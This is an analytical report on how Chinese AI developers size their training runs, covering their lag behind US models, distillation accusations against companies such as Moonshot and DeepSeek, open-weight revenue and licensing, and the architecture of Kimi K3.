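How much a follower saves through cheaper methods depends on how far behind it is. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap has probably narrowed since. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was eight points, which would be about seven months of progress at the frontier's earlier rate of 14 points a year. Both figures can be right if the frontier has recently risen faster.

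Kimi K3 came closer still in July. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but K3 also came third on an independent index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a gap of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

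News coverage often gives the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily had it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are differences in benchmark scores, which shrink as both sides approach full marks, so they can't be converted into months or compute.

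Release dates also understate how far ahead the leaders are. A forum discussion, *the gap between US and Chinese models is < 2 months*, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Anthropic's slightly weaker Opus 4.6, released in February. Those dates suggest a lag of two months at most. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, and K2.6 was probably only weeks old when Moonshot released it, so the real lag may have been about six months.

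### The compute needed to match an older model

With a lag of seven months and a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, the first part of the saving is:

6^(7/12) ≈ 2.8

A threefold saving from distillation raises the total saving in training compute from 2.8-fold to about 8.5-fold. If a leading model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a follower could match it seven months later with about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

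Chinese developers use roughly that much compute. V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and K3's took between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. Following the frontier could therefore explain the size of these runs without further assumptions about the developers' preferences. The match is weak evidence, however, because the result changes a lot with the lag.

| Lag | Saving from cheaper methods | With a threefold saving from distillation |
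|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 × | 5.5 × |
| 7 months | 2.8 × | 8.5 × |
| 9 months | 3.8 × | 11.5 × |
| 14 months | 8.1 × | 24 × |

The saving depends as much on the rate of improvement. If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, matching a frontier model seven months later without distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.2. If it improves twentyfold a year, the same lag reduces the compute by a factor of 5.7.

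Multiplying the two savings may also count part of the benefit twice. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so their sixfold figure does not directly include what one model gains from learning from another. But it does include better training data, some of which the leaders generated with their own earlier models. A follower that distils a leader's model gets some of the same improvement. This probably happened with reasoning models, which account for much of the recent progress in methods and could easily be reproduced by training on examples of their reasoning. The total saving would be 8.5 if the two savings did not overlap and about three if they overlapped completely, so it is probably somewhere between.

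The calculation covers only matching a model that was at the frontier seven months earlier. Since then, the leaders have developed better methods and done larger training runs. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rises by 0.55 a year, or 0.32 in seven months. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer has to multiply its training compute by e^(0.32 ÷ 0.168), or nearly seven. A developer that relied on distillation also loses that help once it catches up, because no available model is then much stronger than its own.

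### Accusations of distillation and China's reply

American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have terms that restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. At least 10 million of those exchanges were MiniMax's. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

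In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They allege that the companies took billions of tokens from American models through resellers known as transfer stations and through subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and that this cut the time and money they needed to train a frontier model.

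The advisory doesn't estimate how much compute distillation saved, and parts of it are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 and V3 first came out, so only later versions of R1 and V3 could have been trained on their outputs. The claim that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 for K3 is more plausible, but Fable 5 was one of the newest American models when K3 appeared, so Moonshot probably used its outputs in post-training, after most of the pretraining was finished.

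Billions of tokens are also a tiny fraction of the trillions that these companies use in pretraining, so the alleged distillation cannot have replaced the pretraining runs in the earlier tables. The compute estimates for those runs include every token a developer trained on, whatever its source. Billions of tokens can still matter, since DeepSeek needed only 4 billion to pass much of R1's reasoning on to other models.

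Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. The American advisory also describes distillation as a legitimate technique, so the dispute is about its scale, the use of false accounts and breaches of the terms of use.

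A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving falls between these views. A saving of that size is a large advantage, but not large enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

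Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and much of what it found concerns smaller models. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was that the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. The evidence shows that distillation is common in China, but it gives little indication of how much compute distillation saves the companies training the largest models.

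### Whether followers will keep their access

Blocking distillation is difficult because, according to the advisory, the Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers and switch automatically when one route closes. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's April plan would worry Chinese developers much. That doubt was justified if Moonshot did get data from Fable 5 soon after its release.

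The advisory recommends a subtler defence, in which American companies slightly alter their answers to suspicious accounts so that the data looks normal but is less useful for training. A follower would then have to check the data it collects, which would reduce the benefit of collecting it.

Keeping a model unreleased works better than either of these, because nobody can distil a model that only its developer can use. Epoch AI expects that leaders might keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Followers would then learn from the best model they could access. If that model were six months old, a follower's model that learned everything from it would still be six months behind the frontier.

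Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

### Why ByteDance says it will not distil

ByteDance is not one of the six companies that the advisory names. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told its Seed team in July 2026 that it would not rely on distillation (TechNode, *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation*, 2026). In December, Zhu Wenjia of Seed explained the decision at a company awards ceremony, saying that the team had discussed distillation internally and that it would be the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months (邓 and 张, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, 2026).

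One of Zhu's objections is that the method will stop working. When a model reasons in readable text, another developer can train on its steps as well as its answer. Zhu expects future models to do more of their thinking in latent space, as internal numbers that they never turn into words, and expects the reasoning outsiders can still collect to be strange and less useful. Some developers may already be moving this way. In 2025, Seed researchers published a model that passes its data through the same layers several times before producing a word, and 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar design.

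This would reduce the value of distillation but not eliminate it. A follower could still train on final answers, finished code and the actions a model takes while using software. But it would have to rediscover the reasoning behind them, most likely through reinforcement learning, which takes compute.

Zhu's other objection is that distilled data hides whether pretraining worked. Suppose Seed pretrains two models and one is clearly better. If it then trains both on a large amount of excellent data from a stronger model, they may score similarly, and Seed can't tell which pretraining method to use next time. Zhu said that a few trillion tokens of distilled data can improve a model quickly, but that a developer that doesn't know how the data was made learns nothing about making its own. 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026) identifies Zhu as ByteDance's head of post-training, so the warning was about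 good results in Zhu's own area.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing a model before post-training, as DeepSeek did when it compared the pretrained versions of V3.2 and V4. But those tests don't predict well how the model will later work as an agent, which is what many customers pay for. The objection matters most for very large runs. A company decides whether to spend months of chip time on one by looking at how much smaller runs gained from extra pretraining. If distilled data has hidden those gains, the large run looks like a worse investment than it is.

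ByteDance has other reasons to say this. It has far more chips than the other Chinese developers, so it can more easily give up a threefold saving, and it rents many of them from American companies that would not want a customer suspected of distillation. Outsiders can't check whether Seed keeps to the policy. Still, a company trying to make its strategy look safe would not admit, as Zhu did, that Seed is clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic and might suffer badly if it fails to catch up.

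A developer that builds everything independently also needs compute outside the final training run. Seed estimates that producing 100 trillion usable tokens of artificial training data might mean generating about 1,000 trillion and discarding the rest, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). With a model of V4-Pro's size, that would take about 10^26 FLOP (2 × 49 billion × 1,000 trillion), ten times as much as V4-Pro's own pretraining. When a developer distils an American model, American chips generate the data. A developer that refuses to distil needs more compute in total, but making data uses some of it and leaves fewer chips for the largest run.

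### When following keeps runs small

A follower has to keep increasing the size of its training runs even if it never tries to catch up, because the leaders increase their training compute about fivefold a year, on Epoch AI's estimate. To stay exactly seven months behind, with the same help from distillation each time, it has to increase its own compute just as fast. Following therefore makes its runs smaller than the leaders' by a fairly constant factor.

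Combining fivefold growth in compute with sixfold improvement in methods gives a thirtyfold yearly rise in effective compute at the frontier. That makes it possible to estimate the lag that a shortage of training compute would cause:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap ÷ saving from distillation) ÷ ln(30)

A developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leaders' would be about eight months behind without distillation, and about four months behind if distillation cut the compute it needed to a third. These lags are close to those Epoch AI has measured, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match may be luck. A lag is also poor evidence that a developer has chosen to follow, because a company that trained the largest model it could with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be just as far behind.

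Losing access to stronger models would add about four months to the developer's lag, unless it tripled its training compute. Its choice would depend on whether it has enough chips and whether its customers would accept a model further behind the frontier. A company that sells cheap help with routine coding could let the lag grow, while one that had promised its investors a frontier model would want the larger training run.

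| Goal | Can distil the model it wants to match? | Training compute, as a share of the leader's latest run |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frontier of seven months ago | Yes | 5% |
| Match the frontier of seven months ago | No | 14% |
| Match today's frontier | Yes | 33% |
| Match today's frontier | No | 100% |

A developer that follows the frontier can therefore keep its largest run small if it accepts a lag of several months, can still use the leaders' best models and learns their methods soon after they do. If any of these conditions stops holding, it needs a larger run. To pass the leaders, it needs at least as much compute as they use, unless it has better methods. If the leaders used 10^26 FLOP seven months ago and have kept up the trend of fivefold yearly growth, they now use about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 22 times what a follower needs to stay seven months behind. DeepSeek's estimated 35,000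 B300-equivalents could finish a run of that size in about eight weeks if none were used for experiments or customers.

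## Open weights, low revenue and the payback of a large run

A developer with enough chips for a frontier-sized run still has to decide whether the run is worth the money. Sales seem to give Chinese developers little reason to pay for one, since most publish their weights and together they earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. But a single run is cheap compared with what these companies raised from investors in 2026, and a good model can benefit its developer in ways other than sales.

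### How an open-weight developer earns money

A developer that gives its weights away can still charge for running the model. People subscribe to its chatbot or coding tool, and other companies pay for each token their software sends or receives. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarises an Epoch AI report on these businesses. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer apps had 27.6 million monthly users, about 6% of whom paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for a chatbot are mostly chips. MiniMax's sales to businesses and software developers had a gross margin of 69.4%.

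Some developers also install models on a customer's own machines. Zhipu got 73.7% of its 2025 revenue this way, from customers such as state-owned companies and banks, at a gross margin of 48.8%. But each installation takes a lot of engineers' time, and Zhipu has deliberately cut back. Installations brought in only 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. This weakens one reason given earlier for Zhipu to keep its models small, that customers need to fit them on their own hardware.

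Cloud companies can earn money from an open model without charging for it, because customers rent servers to run it. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about $7.3 billion a year. Its sales of access to models were about $2.4 billion a year as of August, so most of its AI revenue probably comes from renting out computing power and related services.

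### Why rival hosts hold the price down

Anyone with enough chips can sell a model whose weights are public. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models and the companies that host them. A day later 12 rivals were selling it, and by September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. In those 20 days, 张 reports, use of the model on OpenRouter grew by 17%, but Zhipu's share fell from 88% to 22%, so Zhipu was processing about 70% fewer tokens a day.

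The problem is probably less severe outside OpenRouter, since a company with a direct contract can't change hosts so easily. But by one estimate in the same article, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

Rival hosts can charge less than Moonshot for Kimi K3 because their prices only have to cover the cost of serving, while Moonshot's also have to pay for its research. K3 takes about 2.1 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, computing power equal to one H100 could process about 3.4 million K3 tokens an hour. At $2 an hour, that costs about $0.58 per million tokens, while Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. The real cost is probably several times higher, because K3 needs expensive linked chips and some of them sit idle outside busy hours. Even so, a host could charge much less than Moonshot and make a profit.

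*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared output prices when K3 came out in July. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) is the source for the last column, which gives the cost of running every test in Artificial Analysis's index of model capability.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full set of tests |
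|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | — |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 |

K3's tokens cost 30% as much as Fable 5's, but running the tests on K3 cost 43% as much, partly because it used about 130 million output tokens, twice the median for other models. Output prices can also mislead because they leave out spending on input. Aiproem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* reports that coding tools reread the same files so often that customers spend most of their money on reused input, which developers sell at a discount.

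DeepSeek makes a good profit on each token despite its low price, but it has to sell a lot of them. Fortune (2026) gives the price of V4-Pro as $0.87, down from $3.48 at launch less than three months earlier. By the calculation used for K3, serving V4-Pro costs about $0.28 per million tokens, which leaves a margin of nearly 70%. Epoch AI estimates the margin at 70 to 80%.

### What openness brings in return

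Publishing its weights brought Moonshot customers it probably would not have had otherwise. Its first Kimi model was closed, and according to the technology blog Interconnected, the response was so poor that the company published the weights of later ones. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing an internal letter by Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, reports that the company's overseas revenue rose almost fourfold and its paying subscribers by 170% after it released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. The American coding company Cursor has built one of its own models on Kimi. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter.

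Outsiders also improve open models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Luong thinks this openness has sped up progress across Chinese developers. Openness also gives each developer less reason to pay for a very large run, because publishing the resulting model helps competitors catch up.

Releasing open weights can also help with hiring. In his 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said that open source is more a matter of culture than of business, and that giving work away makes a company attractive to engineers.

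Other companies also serve some of the users of DeepSeek's models on their own chips. According to 张, DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, which would be difficult if it had to serve all of those users itself. This is a reason to expect larger runs from open-weight developers. However, the companies that serve DeepSeek's models also keep most of the money from doing so.

### What the Kimi K3 License restricts

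Moonshot has tried to get some of that money back. It offered K3 only through its own service from July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27 under a new licence. The main clause, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies to any company with a "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that sells access to models. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months.

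The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3, so nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. K2's licence was much looser and only required very large products to display the name "Kimi K2".

Companies can still run K3 for their own staff without an agreement. Sacra adds that the clause doesn't cover end-user products that use the model as one part of a feature. So a law firm could use K3 internally, and a software company could probably build it into a drafting tool, without paying Moonshot.

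Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what the three American companies earn from K3, according to people familiar with the talks. The talks were at an early stage in August, and the two sides had not agreed on how to split the revenue or how to check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot already had agreements with some smaller platforms.

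If a company in DeepSeek's position now gets 8% of customers' spending on its models, a 30% share of the other 92% would raise its income more than fourfold. That is the most it could expect, because hosts would pass some of the cost on to customers or promote models that they can sell without paying a share.

There is some evidence that the licence supports K3's price. When Moonshot published the weights, OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. But this was only the first day, and few companies have the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so there might have been little competition even without the licence.

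Moonshot may have trouble enforcing the licence. American copyright law generally requires a human author, and it is unclear whether the law protects weights produced by automated training. A contract also makes Moonshot easier to sanction. As Interconnected points out, the US government may have little power to stop an American company from downloading a free file, but it can forbid a contract with a Chinese supplier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

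Other developers are trying similar arrangements. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) describes them as a shift to "paid weights". In October, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for selling access to models, and reportedly agreed to share the revenue with Zhipu. Neither the share nor the amount is public.

### Developers that keep their best models closed

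A developer that keeps its weights private prevents any other company from hosting the model. ByteDance does this with its main Doubao models. Alibaba has at times offered its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, while continuing to publish the weights of others. One of these closed models was Qwen3-Max, from 2025. Luong estimates that its training took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than V4-Pro's pretraining.

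Alibaba has since partly reversed its position. It released Qwen3.8-Max under a licence that requires companies selling AI services to sign a commercial agreement once their revenue passes $50 million, according to Forkast. BestHub reports that MiniMax has restricted commercial use of its M2.7 model, though personal projects and academic research remain free.

These decisions don't show that open developers train smaller models. K3 is open and probably took about as much compute as Qwen3-Max, or somewhat more. A closed model should earn more per token, which makes a large run easier to justify, but its developer also has to find all the chips to serve it. Alibaba and ByteDance can do that with their large clouds, but Moonshot could not, since it had to stop selling subscriptions within days of K3's launch.

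### Revenue in China and the United States

In August 2026, Huxiu put the combined annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at perhaps a little over $2 billion, based on official statements and market rumours. OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published that September, found that Chinese AI companies were still far behind American ones in revenue and profitability. The table's figures for individual companies come from summaries of Rhodium's work in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The Chinese revenue figures are for various months between March and August.

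| Developer | Annualized revenue | Gross margin | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | — | — |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | — | — |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | — | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | — |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% | 163 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | — | 34 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |

Including Kuaishou, a video company, the Chinese total is $10.7 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access, so they omit much of the two companies' AI revenue. The American figures are not fully comparable either. According to Epoch AI, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own cut as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price. These omissions and accounting differences are far too small to explain a tenfold gap in revenue.

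Revenue figures for Chinese developers go out of date quickly. Zhipu's annualized revenue rose about twentyfold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Epoch AI's figures for September put Zhipu at $1.8 billion and DeepSeek at about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's estimate.

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about ten times the size of V4-Pro's pretraining. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes:

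10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

70 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

About 32,000 H100s could finish the run in 90 days. A Chinese company that had to pay twice as much per hour for scarce chips would spend $280 million.

If final runs take 10 to 20% of research compute, as they roughly did at MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI, the whole research programme, including the final run, costs $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. Developers pay for this out of gross profit, because the rest of their revenue covers the cost of providing the service. The next table shows how long each company would take to cover the cost of the programme if it spent all its gross profit on it. DeepSeek's range covers annualized revenue from $0.5 billion to $1 billion.

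| Developer | Gross profit per year | Time to earn back the run | Time to earn back the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | 12 months | 5 to 10 years |
| DeepSeek | $0.2 to 0.45 billion | 4 to 7 months | 1.5 to 6 years |
| Zhipu | $0.4 billion | 4 months | 1.5 to 3.5 years |
| Anthropic | $42 billion | 1 day | 6 to 12 days |

On these numbers, no Chinese model company could pay for the whole programme from sales before the resulting model was out of date. DeepSeek and Zhipu could pay for the run itself, though salaries and other costs would make that harder than it looks from the table.

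Low revenue is a better argument against starting a frontier programme than against making its final training run bigger. A company deciding whether to compete at all has to consider the cost of the whole programme. A company that already has the researchers and the experiments, and is choosing between a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^26, needs only about $110 million more for the larger run, plus the cost of some larger trials.

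Low prices also slow the payback. If half of the price is gross profit, a developer has to sell about 5.6 trillion output tokens at Fable 5's price to make $140 million in gross profit, 19 trillion at K3's price, and about 320 trillion at DeepSeek V4's. Income from input tokens would reduce all three numbers.

K3 gives a rough example of payback. Moonshot's annualized revenue was about $300 million in June, according to Taboga, and about $1 billion in Rhodium's September comparison. If K3 brought in the whole increase and a quarter of it was gross profit, about the same share as at Zhipu, K3 would earn about $15 million a month. If its pretraining took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it cost about $28 million, which K3 would earn back in two months. Recovering the cost of the research programme behind it would take another 8 to 17 months. Moonshot released K3 a year after K2, so K3 might just recover both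 costs before its successor arrives, if no rival undercuts it first.

### Who pays when sales are too low

Chinese developers have spent heavily on research while their revenue was still small. MiniMax's research and development cost 2.5 times its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Moonshot must have trained K3 when its annualized revenue was at most a few hundred million dollars, which is roughly what the research programme behind the model cost.

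Investors covered the difference. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, 凤凰网 reports. The 2026 total averages $6.7 billion per company, enough for five to ten research programmes of the kind described above. DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July but by late August was seeking another $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion, according to Nolan (2026).

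A successful model makes raising money easier. Investors valued Moonshot at more than $20 billion in May, before K3, and at $50 billion in August. To raise $140 million, it would have had to sell about 0.7% of the company in May but less than 0.3% in August. K3 was only one reason for the increase, since investors were paying high prices across the industry. But a run that raises a company's value by just $1 billion can pay for itself several times over, even if the company sells no tokens.

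The same investors can also sell a company's shares when it falls behind. Between July 15 and 17, as Moonshot launched K3, Zhipu's shares lost 35% of their value and MiniMax's lost 17%. Taboga warns that the launch coincided with other bad news for technology shares, so it may not have caused the whole fall. But Alibaba and Tencent, which have other businesses, lost only about 1%. A company that depends on selling shares to pay for chips therefore has a reason to train a large model even if its customers won't cover the cost.

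Rhodium Group thinks continued expansion in China depends on the stock market, because Chinese AI companies rely heavily on shares and bank loans and have not yet turned to bonds. If share prices fall, model companies would have to get by on their gross profit. Low revenue might then suddenly limit training runs after seeming not to matter.

Platforms have more money to draw on. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) on capital investment in the first half of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 0.5% of that, and the whole programme 2 to 5%. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, was negative in those six months, and Alibaba decided to raise HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling new shares. So they can afford a single run on chips they already have, even though they are short of money for data centres.

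ByteDance has even less need to fund a large run by selling tokens. Its video model, Seedance, has made very short drama series much cheaper to produce, and their producers advertise on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to find viewers. An industry source cited by 张 says that advertisers of AI-made dramas have spent as much as 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day on ByteDance's platforms. Eight days at that peak rate would cover the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, though some of the producers would have advertised even without Seedance. 张's outlet, Wallstreetcn, also reported that ByteDance made a profit of about $20 billion in the first half of 2026, after heavy spending on AI.

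Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that a developer will use only a small part of its compute ceiling. Revenue mainly affects how many chips a company buys or rents, and an estimate of the ceiling already reflects that decision. A forecaster who starts from the chips a company has and then lowers the forecast because the company earns little counts the same shortage of money twice. Companies that rent chips by the month or could rent theirs to others are an exception, because they can still save money by training less.

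The argument from revenue gets stronger as runs grow. At the same rates, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion and the programme behind it $7 billion to $14 billion, more than the four model companies each raised on average in the first eight months of 2026. The run would also occupy about 130,000 B300-equivalents for 90 days, the entire estimated stock of an average top-five Chinese developer. A model company would need much higher revenue, or another year of fundraising like 2026, to attempt it, while ByteDance could pay for it out of profit.

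## Developers that have chosen larger pretraining runs

In 2026 Moonshot nearly tripled the size of its base model, Alibaba released a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and ByteDance reportedly started work on one with up to 10 trillion. Each company could have kept its old base model and used the chips for post-training, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. These decisions are therefore evidence against the idea that Chinese developers have settled on small runs. The strength of that evidence depends on how much compute the models take to train, which can't be determined from parameter counts alone.

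### Moonshot's case for a larger base model

Moonshot has explained its decision in the most detail. In its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and admits that the model still trails the best American ones.

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's argument for larger base models. A developer can improve a model by making it bigger and training it on more data, or by giving it more reinforcement learning and more time to reason. Moonshot thinks open developers have worked hard on reasoning and reinforcement learning but have hardly enlarged their base models, most of which still have around a trillion parameters. If they keep applying better post-training to similar base models, Moonshot expects their models to become much alike and fall further behind the best closed ones.

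Moonshot is right about model sizes but less so about training compute. Open developers were already doing larger pretraining runs before K3, mostly by training on more text. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, fewer than Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion. Its pretraining still took more than twice as much compute, because Zhipu used nearly twice as many tokens and more active parameters. DeepSeek tripled its pretraining compute between V3 and V4-Pro.

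The prediction of a widening gap has less support. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, when the open models' base models were the size that Moonshot considers too small. A month after K3 came out, GLM-5.3, which has about a quarter as many parameters, overtook it on a test of office work. But K3 came closer to the frontier than any earlier open model, and some of its remaining weaknesses are in areas where post-training may not be enough. For example, in its launch post, Kimi (2026) reports scores of 43.5 for K3 and 53.3 for Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

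In the launch post, Moonshot also presents K3 as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and points out that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. The post is advertising, but it accurately describes what the company had been doing for a year.

### What it took to train a model of K3's size

Much of K3's design deals with problems that get worse as a model grows. A company that preferred small runs would have had little reason to do this work.

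The first problem is that ordinary attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, whose arithmetic grows in proportion to the length. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, and at each token it erases some of the old content and writes in something new. The summary loses details, so the other 24 layers use full attention.

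Depth causes another problem, because most models add each layer's output to a running total, and by the ninetieth layer the contribution of the first few is hard to pick out. K3's layers can instead draw selectively on earlier results. Storing and sending the output of every layer would take too much memory, so Moonshot groups the layers into blocks of 12 and keeps one combined result for each block.

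K3 also has 896 experts in each layer, and training slows down if some of them receive far more tokens than others. Developers usually correct this by repeatedly adjusting each expert's chance of selection by a small fixed step. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, small steps take too long to work and large ones make the load swing back and forth. Moonshot instead calculates the right adjustment directly from the tokens' scores for each expert. Its software also copies busy experts onto other chips so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. Moonshot proved that a limited number of copies is always enough. For example, if 64 chips share the 896 experts, no chip needs more than 14 extra ones.

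Very large values can build up as data passes through many multiplications, and they can ruin a training run. K3 limits these values to 100 inside its experts.

Moonshot published the weights and the software for balancing experts. Other developers can use the software, which makes the next very large Chinese model somewhat easier to train.

### How Moonshot used its efficiency gain

Moonshot reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2. According to Neurohive, this means that K3's design and training methods reach the same error on unseen text as K2's with about 40% of the FLOP. The gain comes partly from the new architecture and partly from better data and retuned settings, such as the learning rate and the number of tokens per parameter.

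If Moonshot had only wanted another model as good as K2's base model, it could have pretrained one with much less compute:

3.0 × 10^24 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

K3's pretraining took 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or eight to 25 times as much. More than half of the increase in effective compute over K2 came from the larger run, and the rest came from efficiency. The efficiency estimate is Moonshot's own, but if the true gain were smaller, extra compute would account for an even larger share of the increase.

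Moonshot did not put low serving costs first when it designed K3. It could have added experts while keeping the number of active parameters near K2's 32.6 billion, which would have made K3 larger than K2 without increasing the computation per token. Instead, active parameters rose 3.2-fold, slightly faster than total parameters, which rose 2.7-fold. That tripled the computation needed to serve each token, before any savings on long texts. Kimi recommends running K3 on systems of at least 64 linked chips, which few Chinese companies have, and Moonshot itself ran short of capacity within days of the launch.

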